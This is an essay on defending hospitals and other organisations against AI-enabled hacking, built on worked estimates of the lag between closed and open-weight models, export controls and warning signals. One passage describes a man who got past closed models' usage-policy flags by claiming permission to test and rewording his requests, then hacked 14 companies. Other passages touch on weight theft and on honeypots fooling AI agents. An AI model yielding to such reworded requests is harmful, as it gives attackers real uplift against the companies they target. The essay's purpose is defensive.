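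Wiblin and Mowshowitz made conditional predictions, and the condition never quite came true, because the weights of Mythos Preview did not leak and defenders had a head start of almost five months. What happened next is therefore not a fair test of either prediction. The same problem applies to Kennedy's forecast, which assumed that there would be no test ban.

Lambert described the warnings about open-weight models as effectively a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm. The warnings would be falsifiable if both sides agreed on a measure and a date. For instance, each side could give a probability that Google will count an average of at least 20 exploited zero-days a month in the first half of 2027. The monthly average was 8 in 2025, and the count for August 2026 was 22. A forecaster who expects a lasting surge might say 70 per cent, and one who thinks August was a blip might say 20.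 By the summer of 2027, one of them would have a Brier score of 0.09 or better and the other 0.49 or worse.

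## Using the forecasts to plan defences

A forecast lag is of little use to a hospital until someone compares it with how long the hospital's own repairs will take. Defenders' preparation window is the time between learning of a capability and facing attackers who have it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a "preparation time" for defenders, but the full window also includes the time attackers take to adopt the capability.

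### Will the hospital finish in time?

If L is the lag, A is the attacker's adoption delay and R is the time the repairs take, a defender who starts work on the day the capability arrives finishes in time if

L + A ≥ R

Suppose a hospital network needs nine months to replace the old servers and medical devices that attackers can reach from the internet, and it starts on the day a developer announces a closed model with a dangerous new ability. It will finish before an open-weight model catches up only if the lag is longer than nine months. AISI's two ranges for the lag, one for 2025 and one for 2026, together run from 4 to 10 months. If every lag in that span is equally likely, the network has a one in six chance of finishing in time.

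The attacker's adoption delay improves the hospital's odds. A skilled group with its software ready might need a month, about the time between the EternalBlue leak and WannaCry, which would give the hospital a 33 per cent chance. Against a gang whose delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, the chance is 65 per cent.

However, a hospital faces more than one gang, and the window closes as soon as the first is ready. If five such gangs work independently, the chance that none is ready before the hospital finishes falls back to 33 per cent. The table also shows the results if the hospital finishes three months sooner or later.

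| Attacker's adoption delay | Done in 6 months | Done in 9 months | Done in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 17% | 0% |
| One month | 83% | 33% | 0% |
| One gang, 0 to 6 months | 94% | 65% | 22% |
| Quickest of five gangs, 0 to 6 months each | 82% | 33% | 1% |

The percentages depend on the assumed distribution. If a lag of seven months is most likely, and the probability falls steadily to zero at four and ten months, the 17 per cent becomes 6 per cent. The effect of three months is large under either assumption.

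A hospital can use the table to decide how much extra to pay for finishing its defences sooner. If being unready means a 10 per cent chance of an attack costing $20 million, the expected loss is $2 million. Against a group that needs one month, finishing in six months instead of nine raises the chance of being ready by 50 percentage points. The faster schedule is therefore worth up to $1 million extra.

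Missing the deadline is also less damaging than the table suggests, because replacing only some of the systems still gives some protection. If the hospital replaces its systems at a steady pace over nine months, it will on average have replaced 77 per cent of them when the open-weight model appears. With the shortest lag, four months, it will have replaced 44 per cent. The hospital should start with the systems that are easiest to attack or that patients most depend on.

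Attackers do not always have to wait for an open-weight model, although everything above assumes they do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each flag by rewording his request. When a provider sells access to a capability without effective safeguards, the lag is zero, and the only remaining delay is the time the attacker takes to use it.

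### Organisations that start from behind

Nine months may be optimistic. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that debates about whether AI favours attack or defence assume a defender who invests and can change quickly. Many defenders are instead what the paper calls trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a UK government survey, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

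The main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company with a security chief and regular audits. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax didn't notice until 30 July. By then they had taken records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches and recommended automated patching and a full inventory of its systems. The company had been trying to modernise for two years.

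Two years is longer than any window in the hospital example. Murphy and Stone accept that one case doesn't prove a trend, and a well-run hospital might do better. But their explanation for the neglect probably applies widely. An organisation that attackers had no financial reason to target could spend too little on security and usually come to no harm, but cheaper attacks remove that protection.

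It is also risky for such an organisation to wait until attacks increase before spending the money, because by then everyone else will be trying to hire the same people. If a region has 30 hospitals and enough contractors to work on ten at a time, and each hospital takes nine months, the three groups will finish in months 9, 18 and 27. The longest window in the example is 16 months (a ten-month lag plus a six-month adoption delay), so two thirds of the hospitals can't finish in time even if work starts immediately.

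If the contractors instead spend one month at each hospital, disconnecting exposed systems from the internet or putting them behind a barrier, they finish all 30 in three months, which is less than the shortest lag. The old machines are still there, but they are much harder for attackers to reach.

An attack also harms people outside the organisation. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and patients had no say in how its computers were patched. A hospital that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security, which is a good argument for public funding.

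### Ready-made defences or long research projects

The researchers who proposed the term HACCA say that which defences are worth funding depends on how quickly HACCAs spread. If people with little programming background will soon be able to run one, governments should fund measures that weak organisations can use immediately, such as established good practice and simple AI tools. If HACCAs stay expensive to run, there is time for ambitious research, which might mean rewriting old software in safer programming languages or producing code with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers specified.

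We can test the rule with invented numbers. A ready-made defence takes two months to install and prevents 40 per cent of the damage. A research project takes 36 months and then prevents 90 per cent. Without either, attacks cause one unit of damage a month from the month they begin. The table gives the total damage over four years.

| | Attacks begin in month 6 | Attacks begin in month 30 |
|---|---|---|
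| No new defence | 42 | 18 |
| Ready-made defence | 25.2 | 10.8 |
| Research project | 31.2 | 7.2 |

The ready-made defence is better than the research when spread is fast but worse when it is slow, and the choice also depends on the planning horizon. Over five years instead of four, the two options tie at 32.4 units even if attacks begin in month 6, and over any longer period the research is better. A government that cares about the next decade therefore shouldn't drop its research because the next year looks dangerous. The HACCA researchers likewise want both options and use the speed of spread only to set the balance between them.

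For a trailing-edge organisation, the time to install a new defence can matter as much as the time to invent it. If the hospital needs another year after month 36 to install it, the research prevents nothing within the four years, and the ready-made defence is better in both columns. Murphy and Stone expect this problem with AI tools that monitor networks or keep an inventory of devices, because every organisation's network is different and someone has to fit the tool to it. The benefits of tools that help software companies write and check code should reach weak organisations more easily, through ordinary updates.

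Even updates can take a long time to arrive. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 affected OpenSSL, a component that many other products use to encrypt connections. The fix was simple, and companies running ordinary web servers installed it quickly. Customers with industrial control systems or network equipment had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. That took weeks, and some customers never got a fix because the manufacturer had gone out of business. Hospitals own a lot of equipment that depends on its manufacturer for updates.

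### Adaptation buffers

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues more generally for preparing over restricting in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models.

Toner distinguishes two things a policy might try to control: the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Building frontier models takes enormous computing clusters, so governments can realistically track who has those clusters. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so governments have to watch a growing number of people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less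 uranium each year. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and their controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her suggestions for cyber defence include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers get equivalents, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she isn't a security expert and offers these as rough ideas.

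The buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before it arrives, so either delaying the spread or forecasting the capability earlier lengthens it. In the hospital example, a hospital that starts three months before the model's announcement finishes six months after it, and its chance of finishing before a group that needs one month rises from 33 to 83 per cent. Delaying the spread so that every possible lag is three months longer raises that chance by the same amount.

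But if an early forecast is wrong, the hospital will already have spent the money. That matters little if the money went on work it would have to do eventually, like replacing unsupported servers, but more if it went on defences against one particular kind of attack.

Toner accepts that her approach might fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Critical infrastructure might also prove too hard to fix in the time available. Her argument doesn't extend to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, where she is much less confident that society could adapt.

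She also favours limited delay, and considers it useful to keep new frontier models private until open equivalents appear months or years later. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about permanent restriction, which needs ever more surveillance, and much less about a delay of a few months. The HACCA researchers take a similar position. They want to delay the spread, but think that trying to prevent it altogether would be infeasible and would sacrifice too many beneficial uses. The hospital table supports them, because a few extra months can be decisive for a defender who is already working, though they help very little if the defender hasn't started.

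### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders, is meant to help them get more done during the lag without changing its length. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that the first members were organisations that maintain critical software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic added 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June 2026.

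Choosing software makers as members of Glasswing was sensible because one fix by Microsoft or Apple can protect a huge number of customers, and the members found thousands of flaws before GLM-5.3 became available. But a fix protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. If a hospital receives 50 patches a month and can test and install only 20, its backlog grows by 30 a month, and attackers can study each uninstalled patch for clues about how to get in. A programme like Glasswing therefore also needs to help slow organisations install patches.

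Access can also stop without warning. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that a US export-control order in June required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. Access returned on 1 July, but a European hospital whose defences depended on one of the models would have lost weeks of a window that may last only a few months.

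The HACCA researchers describe three tiers of differential access, which is the general version of this idea. Developers would promote low-risk cyber abilities to everyone, vet and monitor the users of riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a small group of trusted defenders. Those defenders could test networks for water and power companies. This testing seems particularly useful for trailing-edge organisations, because a hospital with two security staff can't do much with a powerful model but could act on a short list of the worst weaknesses in its network.

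The difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender. The hacker in Addis Ababa described his work in the same way a legitimate tester would, and Uren concludes that nobody can tell the two apart without knowing the user's intent. Checking identities and contracts helps, but it takes time and favours large companies that already have good security.

### Lengthening the lag

Better security for model weights can prevent theft, which is one way the lag could drop to zero. The HACCA researchers discuss capping how much data can leave a data centre. At a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a 1.4-terabyte model would take 140 days, and by then the developer might well have noticed the theft or replaced the model. The cap would not protect attack scaffolding, which is small enough to copy out within seconds.

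Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security work mattered most (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring Irregular business.

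Secure weights benefit the hospital modestly. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a gang stole the model soon after its arrival, the hospital's chance of finishing in time would fall from 33 to 30 per cent. Defence ministries and other targets of foreign intelligence services have much more to gain, because those services are the most likely to steal the model.

The United States is also trying to slow Chinese developers, who make the leading open-weight models. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many US-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule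 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, says it issued the rule to stop companies from getting around existing limits by renting computers in third countries.

The rule could lengthen the lag. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Because the lag grows until the next release, lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would add half the difference, or three months, to Moonshot's average lag. That would move the hospital from the middle column of the table to the left one.

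The real effect will probably be smaller. Other developers also publish weights, including some in countries the rule doesn't target, and only the best open-weight model matters to an attacker. Chinese companies can make up part of the loss by distilling American models or using Chinese chips. The rule also doesn't remove weights that are already public. This is consistent with Toner's view that export controls are realistic for limiting who can train frontier models but useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

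A separate option is to slow the frontier itself. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks very substantial for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

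The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is presumably this short partly because rival companies would keep training. If the hospital used all of those days, its chance of finishing in time would rise by one or two percentage points.

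A pause by the leading developer can even shorten the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose a closed model would reach some ability on 1 January and an open-weight model would follow on 1 June, giving defenders five months with the closed model. If the leader waits until mid-February and the follower keeps to its schedule, defenders have only three and a half months. They keep the full five months only if the follower is delayed by as much, for example because it needs the leader's outputs for distillation. Better security for the weights, one of Anthropic's reasons for pausing, could still help defenders more than the extra six weeks would have.

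Lifland wants a far longer slowdown, lasting many years and agreed with China, mainly to allow time to make superintelligent AI safe. The slowdown would also help hospitals, but only if the agreement covered the developers of open-weight models.

Police can slow the later stages of spread by shutting down the services criminals depend on. Uren gives examples from Operation Endgame, an international police campaign. Bumblebee, a program that criminals use to install other malware, disappeared in May 2024 and was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. Some customers switched to competitors, so attacks were delayed for less time than the services were gone. A few weeks of delay at the right moment could still let many hospitals finish preparing their defences.

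### Is it too late to limit access?

In a joint statement on 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned business leaders that AI is changing cyber risk on a timeline that is "not years, it is months". The statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), asks them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for a break-in.

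The agencies acknowledge that none of this advice is new. Nearly all of it relies on defences that already exist, which suits organisations with only months to prepare. But Equifax's auditors had given similar advice years before its breach, and the company failed to act on it in time. The statement gives boards a reason to hurry but offers no money or staff, and it sets no deadline to measure progress against.

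Uren takes the statement as a sign that the five governments no longer believe they can keep these capabilities from malicious actors, and he agrees. He argues that ordinary hacking no longer needs a frontier model, and that the man in Addis Ababa could have got the same results from a model running on his own computer. He says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and put their effort into security instead of guardrails and export bans.

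He is right about abilities that open-weight models already have. But when he wrote, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws. GLM-5.3 matched it about two months later, when Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3. A hospital that started work on its defences in April would have gained a lot from those extra months. Each new frontier model brings another period before open-weight models catch up, so a delay that comes too late for the last capability can still help with the next one.

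Uren's argument is stronger on priorities. If a government cannot afford both to restrict access and to improve security, security is the safer investment. Restrictions on access can fail all at once if one developer publishes its model's weights, but a hospital that has replaced an insecure server keeps the benefit.

### Indicators and triggers

Organisations that wait for proof of an attack will start too late on any project that takes months. A useful plan states in advance which signals should trigger which actions. Each signal has to come early enough for the action to be finished in time, so slow projects need signals from frontier AI systems, while incident reports are useful only for work a team can finish within days.

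| Signal | Likely notice | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model completes a government test attack that no earlier model could | 4 to 10 months, plus adoption | Start replacing old systems and ask suppliers which products they will keep patching |
| The measured lag falls below the time a project needs | Depends on the project | Isolate the systems first and replace them afterwards |
| An open-weight model matches the closed one at exploitation | About a month for skilled groups | Cut patching deadlines to days and disconnect whatever has no patch |
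| Someone steals frontier weights or leaks an attack framework | Days to weeks | Likely targets of states act as if the model were public |
| The cost of a successful test attack falls below what small victims pay in ransom | Weeks to months | Extend subsidised protection to clinics and small utilities |
| Decoy computers record agents breaking in without human help | None | Staff response teams around the clock, check backups and rehearse working on paper |
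| The lag grows over several releases | Longer than before | Move some money from ready-made defences to research |

The cost signal follows the HACCA researchers' recommendation that tests report the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. The decoys, known as honeypots, are deliberately vulnerable machines that record what attackers do. The same researchers mention early evidence that honeypots may fool AI agents especially easily. A network of honeypots could give governments their first independent count of AI agents in use, although careful attackers would avoid some of them.

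Any single signal can mislead. Suppose each of two independent signals detects 90 per cent of real dangers and gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time. Acting only when both appear cuts false alarms to 4 per cent, but detects only 81 per cent of real dangers. Acting when either appears detects 99 per cent, but raises false alarms to 36 per cent. Reversible steps that cause little disruption, such as faster patching, should therefore need only one signal, and disruptive ones, such as shutting down a hospital's online booking system, should need two.

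Test scores need particular care because they can understate a model's capabilities. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3, settings in the institute's own software made the model look worse than its predecessor. A hospital that had tied its patching deadlines to that score would have kept its usual deadlines, even though the most capable open-weight model so far was already free to download. Planners can guard against this by acting on the highest credible result from any tester until someone has explained why the results differ.
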